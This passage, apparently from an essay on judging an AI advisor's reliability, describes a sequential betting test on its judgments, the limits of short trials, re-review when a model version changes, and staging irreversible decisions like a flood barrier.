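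A version of the twentyfold test lets the client check after every result. The client starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes a fifth of the current total on each judgment at even odds, so a correct judgment multiplies the total by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. If the advisor is no better than a coin flip, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An advisor that is right 60% of the time would typically reach $20 after about 150 results, which would take about 17 years for the city in the first example.

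Small steps can't reveal every danger. An advisor that fails only in a crisis will probably pass a one-year trial, like a fund that hides the risk of a rare collapse. Each new version may also have to start again. If Nolla replaced its model after the 300th patient, Utah could compare the two versions' prescriptions on past cases and have a doctor review only those that differed. If the versions disagreed often, it would be safer to have a doctor approve every prescription again.

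Some decisions can't be tested on a small scale. A city can't build 2% of a flood barrier to see whether the advice was good, but it may be able to decide in stages. It could build a low wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one, then decide in 2040 whether to raise it, when it will know more about both the sea level and the advisor's reliability. The stronger foundations would cost extra, and part of that money would buy time to collect a better record of the advisor's performance.
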